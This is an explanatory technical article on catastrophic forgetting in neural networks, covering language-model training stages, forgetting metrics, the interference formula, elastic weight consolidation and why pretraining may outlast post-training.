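# Catastrophic forgetting and why pretraining outlasts post-training in language models

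## Training in stages and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on what a neural network learned earlier, caused by training it only on new data. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in small networks learning sums, and it has remained a problem in machine learning since. It matters for large language models because developers train them in stages on quite different data, and people who receive a finished model often train it again. Any later stage can damage what the model learned earlier, and what it learned in some stages is damaged more than what it learned in others.

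### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A mid-sized language model is a neural network with several billion weights. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token.

To train the network, one needs a number for how wrong it is, and this number is the loss. For a document with tokens $d_1, d_2, \dots$ the usual loss is

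$$\sum_t -\log P(d_t \mid d_{<t}),$$

where $P(d_t \mid d_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. A probability of 0.9 on the right token adds about 0.1 to the loss, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

The gradient of the loss, $g$, lists for each weight how quickly the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights, written together as $\theta$, a short way in the opposite direction:

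$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha g.$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. In practice, the training program computes $g$ on a batch of examples and rescales it before use, but the principle is the same. The step lowers the loss on that batch. The formula uses no other text, so if the batch contains no old material, the step does nothing to protect performance on old material.

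### The three stages

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) describe the usual three stages of training in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. In stage 1, pretraining, a developer trains the model on a large general corpus, mostly web text. In stage 2, post-training, the developer trains it on a much smaller, more targeted dataset to give it particular abilities or behaviour. Stage 3 is any later fine-tuning, typically by a different party for its own purpose.

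Most companies don't publish the details of the first two stages, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The figures below are for the 7-billion "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each step count in the first four rows is the number of tokens divided by the batch size, and the count for preference tuning is the number of pairs divided by the batch size.

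| Phase | Stage | Data | Peak learning rate | Steps (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,400,000 |
| Midtraining | 1 | 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 48,000 |
| Long-context extension | 1 | 50 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 45.4 billion tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 45,000 |
| Preference tuning | 2 | 150,000 pairs of answers | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,200 |
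| Reinforcement learning | 2 | about 105,000 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,400 |

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on examples of good responses. Preference tuning raises the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

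Stage 2 is small by any of these measures. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, or about one token for every 130 in pretraining. The steps are shorter too. Multiplying the number of steps by the peak learning rate gives a very crude idea of how far training could carry the weights, and by that reckoning pretraining had nearly two hundred times the room of supervised fine-tuning. (Successive steps partly cancel, so the real distances are much smaller in both cases.)

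These numbers vary widely between models. For the Instruct version of the same Olmo 3 model, which answers directly, Ettinger and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on only 3.4 billion tokens, at a somewhat higher learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵. For the 32-billion-parameter model of the previous generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a fine-tuning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶, one-twentieth of that, followed by 2 × 10⁻⁶ for preference tuning and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for reinforcement learning. Findings about how easily the effects of stage 2 are lost could depend on choices like these.

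The stages are less distinct than they look in the table. The midtraining mix for Olmo 3 includes instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Because midtraining counts as part of stage 1, a behaviour that seems to come from stage 2 may have begun in stage 1.

Stage 3 has no standard size. In a fairly typical case, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) set out to teach finished models some new facts in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained four models on 5,000 synthetic news-style passages in a single pass, with one gradient step per passage and learning rates between 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. This was a tiny amount of training compared with either earlier stage, but it did visible harm.

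### Before and after

The basic measure of forgetting is simple. Test the model on the old material, train it on the new, then give it the old test again. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, made this into a standard formula for a sequence of $T$ tasks. Write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$ has finished. Then backward transfer, the effect of later learning on earlier tasks, is

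$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

Each term is the network's accuracy on a task at the end of all training minus its accuracy just after it learned that task. With two tasks, the only term is $R_{2,1} - R_{1,1}$. A positive value means that later training helped the old task, and a large negative value is catastrophic forgetting.

In one of their experiments, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits in twenty successive tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different fixed angle. When the network went through each task's data five times before moving on, backward transfer was −0.40, meaning that its accuracy on a task fell by an average of 40 percentage points between learning it and the end of the sequence. Its final accuracy across all tasks was 43%. The same kind of network reached 89% when the data from all the tasks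 was shuffled together, so it had enough capacity to learn all twenty, and the lower accuracy came from the order of the data.

The same subtraction works for loss instead of accuracy, with the sign reversed because higher loss is worse. Feng and colleagues use loss because their models are small (135 million and 1 billion weights), and small models often score close to chance on question-and-answer tests, where accuracy is too noisy to show much. They record the loss on the stage 2 data immediately after stage 2 and again after stage 3, and measure the loss on general pretraining text at the end. Telling whether the model forgets more from stage 1 or stage 2 requires both measurements. Comparing them is difficult because the two tests differ in difficulty and in how far a score can fall, so a five-point drop on one may not be equivalent to a five-point drop on the other.

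Test conditions also have to stay the same before and after training. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 34.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, when it answered directly, but 11.3% when they switched on its "thinking" mode. No training took place between the two results. Researchers who tested a model in one mode before training and the other mode afterward could mistake a gap of that size for forgetting.

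### What an average score can hide

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before some new training and 60 of the same 100 afterwards. The accuracy has not moved, and the formula above gives a backward transfer of zero. The individual answers might look like this:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 45 | 15 |
| **Wrong before** | 15 | 25 |

A model can lose a quarter of the questions it used to get right and still have the same average accuracy, if it gets an equal number of new ones right. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that gains in knowledge should not cancel losses, since learning to name one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They count the two changes separately. Forgetting is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and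 backward transfer is the share that go from wrong to right. Both are 15% in this example, and the change in average accuracy is only the difference between them.

On multiple-choice tests, some right answers are lucky guesses, and a question guessed correctly before training may well be missed afterward. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that the model either knows the answer or picks at random among the $k$ options. If the accuracy is $a$, the share of questions it gets right by luck is then $(1-a)/(k-1)$. With four options and an accuracy of 60%, that is about 13 questions in 100. About 40% of those 13 will be wrong on the second test, assuming that luck on one test is independent of luck on the other. So about 5 of the 15 apparent losses are probably noise, and genuine forgetting is nearer 10%. Excluding lucky guesses also lowers the number of questions the model could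 truly answer before training from 60 to about 47, so the corrected loss is still around a fifth of the questions it knew.

Both assumptions are rough. Real models favour some wrong options over others, and a model whose errors are consistent will tend to repeat its guesses. When it does, the correction subtracts too much. The correction is still better than ignoring luck, because two models that answer yes-or-no questions at random would show 25% "forgetting" between them on the raw count.

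### Four things a model can forget

The word "forgetting" covers losses of quite different kinds, and at least four are worth keeping apart.

A model can lose facts, skills, answer formats and dispositions. A fact might be the capital of a country or the name of a function in a programming library. A skill, such as solving algebra problems, is a procedure that applies to endless new cases. Answer formats include replying to the question and then stopping, or keeping to a word limit that the user set. A disposition is a tendency to respond in one way when the model could respond in another. The standard example is refusing harmful requests, and a model that stops refusing them has usually learned nothing new about the dangerous subject.

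A test of facts can record a change in answer format as lost facts. Harmon and colleagues manually inspected the answers of models that had gone through extra pretraining on computer code. Asked a plain question about a US president, such a model might reply and then run on into code, often with further answers embedded in it, so the scoring program had trouble finding the real one. Showing the model a few example questions and answers first reduced the problem. Much of the loss was in the format, but the right-to-wrong count cannot show whether the knowledge behind a failed answer is still stored.

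Dispositions also need their own measurements. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares copies of one partly pretrained 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model. The last data before instruction tuning was safety material for one copy and ordinary web text for another. The copies behaved alike after supervised fine-tuning, so a refusal test at that point would not have shown a difference. Under further post-training, however, the safety copy lost less of its tendency to refuse.

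The 5,000-passage experiment shows how much the losses can vary within one model. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and its pretrained predecessor on seven benchmarks unrelated to the news passages. The scores are percentages.

| Test | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| Hard mathematics (MATH-Hard) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
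| Writing code (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Academic knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 |
| Reasoning about stories (MuSR) | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 |

The model's average score on the seven tests fell by 8 points in stage 3, but that average describes none of the tests well. Mathematics fell by 25 points, to slightly below the level of the pretrained model, while reasoning about stories improved a little. Padmanabhan and colleagues call the losses on the last four tests negligible, which is fair for three of them but understates the drop on MMLU-Pro, where the model lost about a tenth of its score. Someone who tested only GPQA would have concluded that fine-tuning on news is harmless, while testing only mathematics would have made the forgetting seem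 much more widespread than it was. Results about forgetting in one area, such as facts, may not hold for others, such as skills or refusals.

### The puzzle

When a user runs stage 3 on unrelated data, reports from language models suggest that the effects of stage 1 survive better than those of stage 2. The theory of forgetting suggests the reverse, because it gives the most recent training the strongest hold on a network. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies of safety training for the view that it is harder for post-training to remove what pretraining put in than the other way round. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that stage 3 generally did the most damage on the tests where stage 2 had brought the largest gains. The correlation between gain and damage was 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98 in three of their models and 0.56 in the fourth, Qwen3-8B, though both quantities include the post-trained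 score, which alone can push a correlation up. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

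## Interference and the trade-off between stability and plasticity

The expectation that the latest training should override earlier training goes back to psychologists who used small neural networks as models of human memory. They found that the networks forgot far more than people do. Their explanation, which still holds, was that everything a network learns goes into the same weights.

### The first experiments

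McCloskey and Cohen trained a network until it had thoroughly learned 17 "ones" sums, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. They then trained it only on the 17 "twos" sums, from 2 + 1 to 2 + 9 and from 1 + 2 to 9 + 2, and kept testing it on the ones. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of this research, reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the twos. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero by the fifteenth. At first the network got worse even at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

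In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood studied forgetting in people by asking them to learn a list of pairs, then a second list that paired the same first items with new partners. With ordinary words, a person might learn "locomotive–dishtowel" and later "locomotive–banana". McCloskey and Cohen gave a network the same kind of task, with an extra input indicating which list to answer from. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) compared the results in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. People could still recall more than half of the first list after their learning of the second had levelled off, whereas the network lost practically all of the first list before it got any answers right on the second.

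McCloskey and Cohen tried several remedies, including more hidden units (the units between input and output), different learning rates and extra training on the first list, but none helped enough. The failure of extra training shows that practice alone does not always protect old learning. It is only weak evidence about whether language models retain pretraining because there was so much of it, since the network was tiny and learned arbitrary pairs.

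Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in a different task, recognition, in which people study a series of items and later judge which of a new set they have seen before. Ratcliff trained networks to reproduce their input and counted a close match between input and output as recognition. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they studied new ones. With more learning, their ability to tell studied items from new ones also fell, or rose and then fell, whereas people get better at this with study. One possible cause is that a network that has learned to copy enough patterns can copy almost anything, so every item looks familiar.

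French's review explains that the early tests were strict, counting an old answer as forgotten unless every output unit was within 0.5 of its correct value. A network that failed could often relearn the material quickly. In some cases, the network had therefore retained more than its score indicated, though later work found cases where it had not.

French concluded that catastrophic forgetting and the most useful properties of these networks both come from their single set of shared weights. Sharing weights lets a network generalize to new inputs and cope with damaged ones, but it also means that new training changes the weights that hold the old answers.

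### The interference formula

The effect of sharing weights can be worked out exactly for a small step. Take a network with one output, $f(x)$, and train it on a new example with input $x_{\text{new}}$ and correct answer $y_{\text{new}}$. Use the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(y_{\text{new}} - f(x_{\text{new}}))^2$, and call the difference inside the brackets the error, $e_{\text{new}}$. The gradient of this loss is $-e_{\text{new}}\nabla f(x_{\text{new}})$, where $\nabla f(x)$ lists how quickly the output for $x$ would rise as each weight goes up. A gradient step therefore changes the weights by

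$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, e_{\text{new}}\, \nabla f(x_{\text{new}}).$$

Now consider an old example, $x_{\text{old}}$, which plays no part in this step. Its output depends on the same weights, so for a small step it changes by approximately $\nabla f(x_{\text{old}}) \cdot \Delta\theta$. Substituting the weight change gives

$$\Delta f(x_{\text{old}}) \approx \alpha \; e_{\text{new}} \; \big(\nabla f(x_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla f(x_{\text{new}})\big).$$

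This change, the interference, is the product of the step size, the error on the new example, and the overlap, which is the inner product of the two gradients. To compute the inner product, we multiply the gradients weight by weight and add the results, so it is large when both outputs are sensitive to the same weights. A language model has one output for every possible token, so the overlap becomes a table of numbers, but the interference is still the product of the same three factors.

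A network with two weights can show forgetting. Let its output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights at 0.5. On the old input (1, 1), it outputs 1, which is correct. On the new input (1, 0), it outputs 0.5, but the correct output is 0, so the error is −0.5. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input, so the overlap between the two gradients is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step on the new example lowers both outputs by 0.05. Once the network has fully learned the new example, $w_1$ is 0 and the output on the old input has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

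This was avoidable, because weights of 0 and 1 give the right answer to both inputs, and training on the two examples together would find them. Training on the new example alone never changes $w_2$, because the second component of its input is zero. If the new input had been (1, −1), the overlap would have been 1 − 1 = 0, and training on it would never have changed the old answer.

No term in the formula refers to the age of the old learning. It makes no difference whether the network learned the old example one step ago or a trillion tokens ago, except through the weights it has now. Pretraining gets no credit for having come first or for having taken longer. If stage 3 changes what the model learned in stage 2 more than what it learned in stage 1, the overlaps must differ. (Equal changes can also do unequal harm. If the right token has a probability of 0.99, it can lose a good deal and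 still come out on top, while a token at 0.51 can't.)

The formula holds only for one small step. The gradients change as the weights move, so the overlap at the start of stage 3 may be a poor guide to the overlap at the end.

### Curvature of the old loss

A change in output is harmful only if it makes the answer worse. If the network had the old example exactly right, its loss was zero, and after the weights move by $\delta$ the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\nabla f(x_{\text{old}})\cdot\delta)^2$. Because the change in output is squared, an increase and a decrease of the same size raise the loss equally. Averaging over all the old examples gives the rise in loss on the old task.

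More generally, for an old task A with loss $L_A$, the standard approximation for a modest move is

$$\Delta L_A \approx g_A \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_A\, \delta,$$

where $g_A$ is the gradient of the old loss before the new training begins. The matrix $H_A$, called the Hessian, describes how that gradient changes from place to place. The first term is the slope of the old loss along the direction moved. The second is its curvature along that direction, multiplied by half the squared distance. At a minimum the slope is zero and only curvature counts. Moving twice as far then does four times the damage, and moving the same distance along a direction with a hundred times the curvature does a hundred times the damage.

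Researchers often drop the slope term because they assume the network has finished learning the old task. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) tested this assumption in small image classifiers that learned one pair of classes and then another. In networks that had learned the old task well, the slope term accounted for between a tenth and about a third of the estimated damage after 20 steps. In a network that had reached only 78% accuracy, it accounted for 57% in the setting where forgetting was slow. Developers usually stop pretraining a language model while its loss is still falling, so the slope term may not be negligible there either. The new training can also move the network down the slope, which helps the old task.

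The curvature term gives an upper bound on forgetting, equal to half the largest curvature in any direction times the squared distance moved. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applied this bound to language models trained on a safety task and then on another task. Models trained on one safety dataset, SaferDialogues, ended in a flatter region of the loss than models trained on the others, and they also forgot less. Each curvature estimate used only 50 training examples, so the estimates are rough.

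An upper limit based on the worst direction is of little use for predicting the effect of a particular second task. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) reports that forgetting of the same first task varied a great deal with the choice of second task. The size of the second task's first gradient was strongly correlated with how much of the first task was eventually forgotten. This roughly fits the interference formula, in which a larger error on the new material produces a larger change everywhere else.

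The evidence is mixed on whether curvature along the new task's gradient predicts forgetting better than the worst case does, though it ought to. *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022) used this curvature to choose the order of several image tasks, and the orders with the most total curvature consistently had the least forgetting. The second-order term suggests the opposite for a single pair of tasks. Perhaps measuring curvature at the start of each task misses too much of what happens over a long sequence, in which the weights move far.

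### Elastic weight consolidation

If damage to the old task depends on which weights move, a training program could make the important ones harder to move. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, did this with a method called elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns a new task B, they minimize

$$L_B(\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i^2.$$

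Here $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on the new task, $\delta_i$ is how far weight $i$ has moved since training on the old task ended, and $F_i$ measures how much the old task depends on that weight. The constant $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task.

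The penalty simplifies the curvature term from the previous section by treating each weight separately. A full Hessian also records how pairs of weights act together, but for a model with a billion weights it would have a billion billion entries. $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information, which near a minimum is equivalent to the second derivative of the loss. To estimate it, one takes the gradient of the log-probability for each of several old examples, squares each entry, and averages over the examples. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that 200 images were enough for a reasonably stable estimate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

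Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They made each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a new fixed pattern. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. With equally stiff springs on all the weights, it forgot much less of the first task but couldn't learn the second well. With springs weighted by $F_i$, it learned the new tasks and still performed well on the old ones.

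They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari video games, returning to each game several times. A score of 1 on a game meant human level or better, so the highest possible total was 10. Under ordinary training the total stayed below 1, because the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. Agents trained with the penalty learned several. These agents also had a few weights reserved for each game, and during training they replayed recent experience from a separate store for each game.

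The Fisher values also show where two tasks share weights. When the shuffling affected only a small square of pixels, the two versions of the digit task relied on similar weights throughout the network. When it affected nearly the whole image, the tasks used largely different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output, where the labels were the same. Tasks with very different inputs can therefore still share weights in part of the network.

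Kwapong tested how well the penalty predicts forgetting when it isn't used to prevent it, by recording the penalty during the first 20 of roughly 400 steps on a new task and comparing it with the forgetting at the end. On tasks that the networks had learned well, the rank correlation was between 0.59 and 0.84 where forgetting was fast, and between 0.33 and 0.58 where it was slow. (A value of 1 would mean that ranking the runs by penalty and by forgetting gave the same order.) The penalty therefore gives some indication of which changes do harm, but in the slow cases it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

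Unlike the plain gradient step, elastic weight consolidation includes a term that refers to the old task. This term requires estimating $F_i$ from old data while that data is still available. Ordinary fine-tuning in stage 3 includes no such term.

### Why new training finds the steep directions

In a trained network, the loss on an old task usually rises steeply along only a few directions in weight space and is nearly flat along the rest. With millions of dimensions, a random change to the weights would lie mostly along the flat directions and raise the loss very little. Weight changes alone therefore don't explain catastrophic forgetting.

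Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that nearly 10% of each new-task update (by squared length) lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions, around 170 times the share expected from a random update. They call this adversarial alignment because the new training moves the network as if someone had picked the most damaging directions.

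Similarity between the tasks doesn't fully explain the alignment, which still appeared when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. Peng and colleagues estimated that the alignment made forgetting about a thousand times worse than it would have been after a random move of the same length.

Their explanation starts with the gradient at a middle layer, which combines the signal coming forward through the earlier layers with the error coming back through the later ones. The gradient therefore depends on the weights of all those other layers. Training on the old task tends to leave weights of low rank, which pass on a few combinations of their inputs strongly and almost wipe out the rest. New-task gradients can then point only along the few directions that survive. The old task's outputs depend on the same directions, so the old loss is steep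 along them.

If this is right, a network with a single layer should largely avoid this effect, because it has no other layers to do the filtering. Experiments by Peng and colleagues matched this prediction. The amount of alignment grew as the rank of the old task fell in networks with two or more layers, but didn't depend on the rank in networks with one.

The mathematical argument is much narrower than the measurements. It covers only linear networks (those whose layers multiply and add but apply no other function) trained to a minimum on the old task with a penalty on large weights. The new data must be a random rotation of the old, and the result applies only to the first step of new training. Peng and colleagues think the result may or may not hold in later steps, because learning new features should raise the rank of the weights and weaken the alignment. The experiments include standard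 nonlinear image networks, but these had learned small tasks, unlike a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

They also tested the idea by intervening. An existing method, gradient projection, removes the part of each update that would disturb the signals going forward on old tasks, and they added a matching correction for the errors coming back. In a sequence of ten image tasks, the correction improved the backward transfer of one version of the existing method from −8.4 points to −1.4. It reduced the alignment but not the distance the weights moved or the overall curvature, so the improvement probably came from the change in direction. Accuracy on each new task just after learning it dropped from 89.6% to 87.9%, a small loss that is typical of methods that protect old learning.

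### The stability-plasticity dilemma

A system that learns over time needs plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to retain what it has already learned. The difficulty of having both is called the stability-plasticity dilemma. The name comes from Stephen Grossberg and Gail Carpenter's work in the 1980s, though *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks* (French, 1997) traces a version of the problem to the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949.

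Grossberg and Carpenter addressed the dilemma with adaptive resonance theory, a family of networks that compare each new input with the categories they have already learned. If the best match is close enough, the network adjusts that category. Otherwise, it assigns the input to an unused unit and leaves the existing categories unchanged. A setting called vigilance determines how close the match must be. High vigilance produces many narrow categories that rarely interfere with one another, while low vigilance produces fewer, broader ones. Designers can use vigilance to choose a balance between stability and plasticity, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

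A lookup table is at one extreme. It stores each answer in a separate place, so adding an entry leaves the others unchanged. In the interference formula, each entry is its own weight, and the overlap between different entries is always zero. But a table of sums can't answer a sum that nobody has entered, however many similar ones it holds.

A network with shared weights can generalize, and the same formula explains why. Suppose $x_{\text{old}}$ is now an input the network has never seen. If its overlap with the training example is large and the correct answers require changes in the same direction, the step also improves the network's answer to the new input. If the correct answers require opposite changes, the same overlap makes that answer worse.

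McClelland and colleagues show both outcomes in one small network. It had learned simple facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly, and represented similar things in similar ways. They then trained it on the fact that a sparrow is a bird, mixed in with the earlier facts. Without further training, it gave the right answers about what a sparrow has and can do where the facts about the robin and the canary agreed, and a compromise where they differed.

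Penguins caused problems because they are birds that swim and can't fly. When McClelland and colleagues trained the network on penguins alone, it began to classify all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that couldn't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, since fish also swim and can't fly, but its answers about other birds got much worse. The same sharing that had helped with sparrows caused these errors.

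Many early attempts to prevent forgetting reduced the overlap between the hidden units that different inputs activate. French's activation sharpening, for example, strengthens the most active hidden units for each input and weakens the rest. This reduced forgetting as long as there weren't too many patterns to learn, but sparse codes like these also generalized less well and made it harder for the network to tell inputs apart.

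Another early result looks more relevant to language models. According to French's review, McRae and Hetherington (1993) first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain. Catastrophic interference disappeared when the network then learned more items from that domain, probably because it had already captured the regularities, so the new items resembled what it had learned and required little change. Pretraining may have the same benefit, but only for new material that follows the same patterns. An exception such as a penguin would still cause interference, and stage 3 data that contradicts what the model learned earlier might too.

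### When old learning gets in the way

Everything described so far is retroactive interference, in which new learning harms old learning. Old learning can also hamper new learning, which is called proactive interference. For example, a person who has learned "locomotive–dishtowel" may find it harder to learn "locomotive–banana" than someone who never saw the first list.

Earlier learning can also help later learning. *Asymmetric interference in 3 to 4 month olds sequential category learning*, which compares infants with simple networks, points out that knowing one category could make a second harder to learn, or easier by providing a contrast. The interference formula doesn't predict which will happen, because earlier learning affects both a network's initial error on the new material and the gradients used to reduce that error.

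Loss of plasticity is a more general problem, in which a network learns new material poorly whether or not the material conflicts with what it knows. Researchers can distinguish the two problems by training the network on several new tasks and comparing it with a fresh network on each. Proactive interference should appear mainly on tasks that conflict with the old one, while loss of plasticity should appear on all tasks. The equally stiff springs in the digit experiment had a similar effect by design, since they held every weight in place regardless of what the second task required.

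A network can have either of these problems without forgetting anything, but both matter for the asymmetry. Stage 3 removes what stage 2 taught through retroactive interference, but pretraining had already shaped the model that stage 2 trained. If pretraining hampered learning in stage 2, the new behaviour may have been weakly established from the start, with the correct response only slightly more probable than the old one. A small change in stage 3 would then be enough to reverse it, even if both earlier stages overlapped equally with the stage 3 data.

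## Why the most recent training should dominate, and when it does not

The interference formula has no term for age, so recent learning has an advantage only because fewer training stages follow it. Stages 2 and 3 can both damage what a model learned in stage 1, but only stage 3 can damage what it learned in stage 2. If every stage does about the same damage, the oldest learning should be the most degraded.

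### The recency argument

Researchers seldom spell this argument out. A reconstruction needs four premises:

1. Later training does not rehearse the old data.
2. Each new stage interferes with what the model learned in all earlier stages.
3. Earlier stages go through more rounds of interference than later ones.
4. The overlap between stages and the size of the weight updates are comparable throughout.

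It would follow that a model retains its latest training best and its earliest training worst. People who make this argument usually don't state premise 4.

Premise 1 is true of the plain gradient step, but later training can include data that rehearses old material. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing pretraining data into later training greatly reduces forgetting, and that text generated by the model itself works just as well. Later data can also rehearse old material by accident. For instance, any English text in stage 3 gives the model practice in English grammar. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes a more surprising case, in which a model memorized email addresses and later forgot them, but some became extractable again after it trained on other text that shared short token sequences with them.

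Whether premise 3 matters depends on when the measurement starts. If each stage's learning is measured from the end of that stage, stage 1 learning goes through two rounds of interference and stage 2 learning goes through one. But a researcher who tests a model just before and just after stage 3 measures one round for both. The premises then predict equal losses, so they would not explain a larger loss for stage 2.

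Premise 4 looks doubtful when compared with actual training recipes. In the Olmo 3 recipe, the learning rate for preference tuning was about one six-hundredth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning. An extra round of interference does very little damage to older learning if its updates are tiny.

### Three tasks in a row

A small example shows how the argument works and how it can fail. It uses a linear model whose output is the inner product of its weights and the input, with every weight starting at zero. There are three tasks, each with one input. Every input has length 1, and the inner product of any two is 0.5.

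We train on one task at a time until its error is zero. Removing an error $e$ changes the weights by a total of $e$ times the input, which moves the output on that task by $e$ and on each of the other two by $0.5e$. With targets of +1, −1 and −1, the outputs change as follows.

| Training | Error to remove | Output on task 1 | Output on task 2 | Output on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
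| Task 1 (target +1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Task 2 (target −1) | −1.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Task 3 (target −1) | −0.75 | −0.125 | −1.375 | −1 |

The final outputs miss their targets by 1.125 on the oldest task, 0.375 on the middle one and 0 on the newest, as expected from the recency argument.

If only the third target changes, from −1 to +1, the first two steps stay the same. The output on task 3 is −0.25 when training on it begins, so the error to remove is 1.25, and removing it raises the other two outputs by 0.625 each. The output on task 1 goes from 0.25 to 0.875, and on task 2 from −1 to −0.375. The final errors are 0.125 on task 1, 0.625 on task 2 and 0 on task 3, so the model retains the oldest task better than the middle one.

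Training on task 3 raised the outputs on tasks 1 and 2 by the same amount. Training on task 2 had left the output on task 1 well below its target, so this increase reduced the error on task 1 from 0.75 to 0.125. The output on task 2 had been on target, so its error rose from 0 to 0.625.

Premise 4 holds in this version because the overlaps are equal and the three updates have similar sizes (1, 1.5 and 1.25). The recency argument must therefore also assume that successive rounds of interference add up rather than cancel. If $e_2$ and $e_3$ are the errors that training removes on tasks 2 and 3, the final error has size $0.5\,|e_2+e_3|$ on task 1 and $0.5\,|e_3|$ on task 2. Task 1, the oldest, ends with a smaller error than task 2 whenever $e_2$ and $e_3$ have opposite signs and $|e_2| < 2\,|e_3|$.

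This is not a rare coincidence in the example. There are four possible patterns of targets, since reversing all three signs changes nothing else.

| Targets | Final error on task 1 | Final error on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| +1, −1, −1 | 1.125 | 0.375 |

The middle task does only slightly better on average (0.50 against 0.56), and the oldest task does better in two of the four cases. Recency should be easier to see in a series of unrelated tasks much longer than these three stages, because random pushes only partly cancel and the oldest task receives the most of them.

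Unequal overlap can also protect the oldest task. With the original targets of +1, −1 and −1, lowering the overlap between task 1 and each of the others to 0.1 gives final errors of 0.165, 0.275 and 0 for tasks 1, 2 and 3. All the interference still runs in the same direction, but less of it reaches task 1.

Under the classical rule, the asymmetry can therefore arise if stage 3 pushes the model in the opposite direction from stage 2, or if it overlaps less with what the model learned in pretraining. But the rule doesn't predict the asymmetry, because other targets and overlaps produce ordinary recency. To explain the asymmetry, we need to show why real stage 3 data so often acts like the third target of +1, or why it overlaps so little with pretraining.

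In more general theories, too, the effect of a task's position depends on how the tasks are related. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) derives a linear model's average final error as a function of task similarity, for any number of tasks. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) finds, also for linear models, that the order with the least forgetting tends to put dissimilar tasks next to each other early. This matches the example with two targets of +1 and one of −1, where the alternating order leaves a total error of 0.75 and either order that keeps the matching targets together leaves 1.5.

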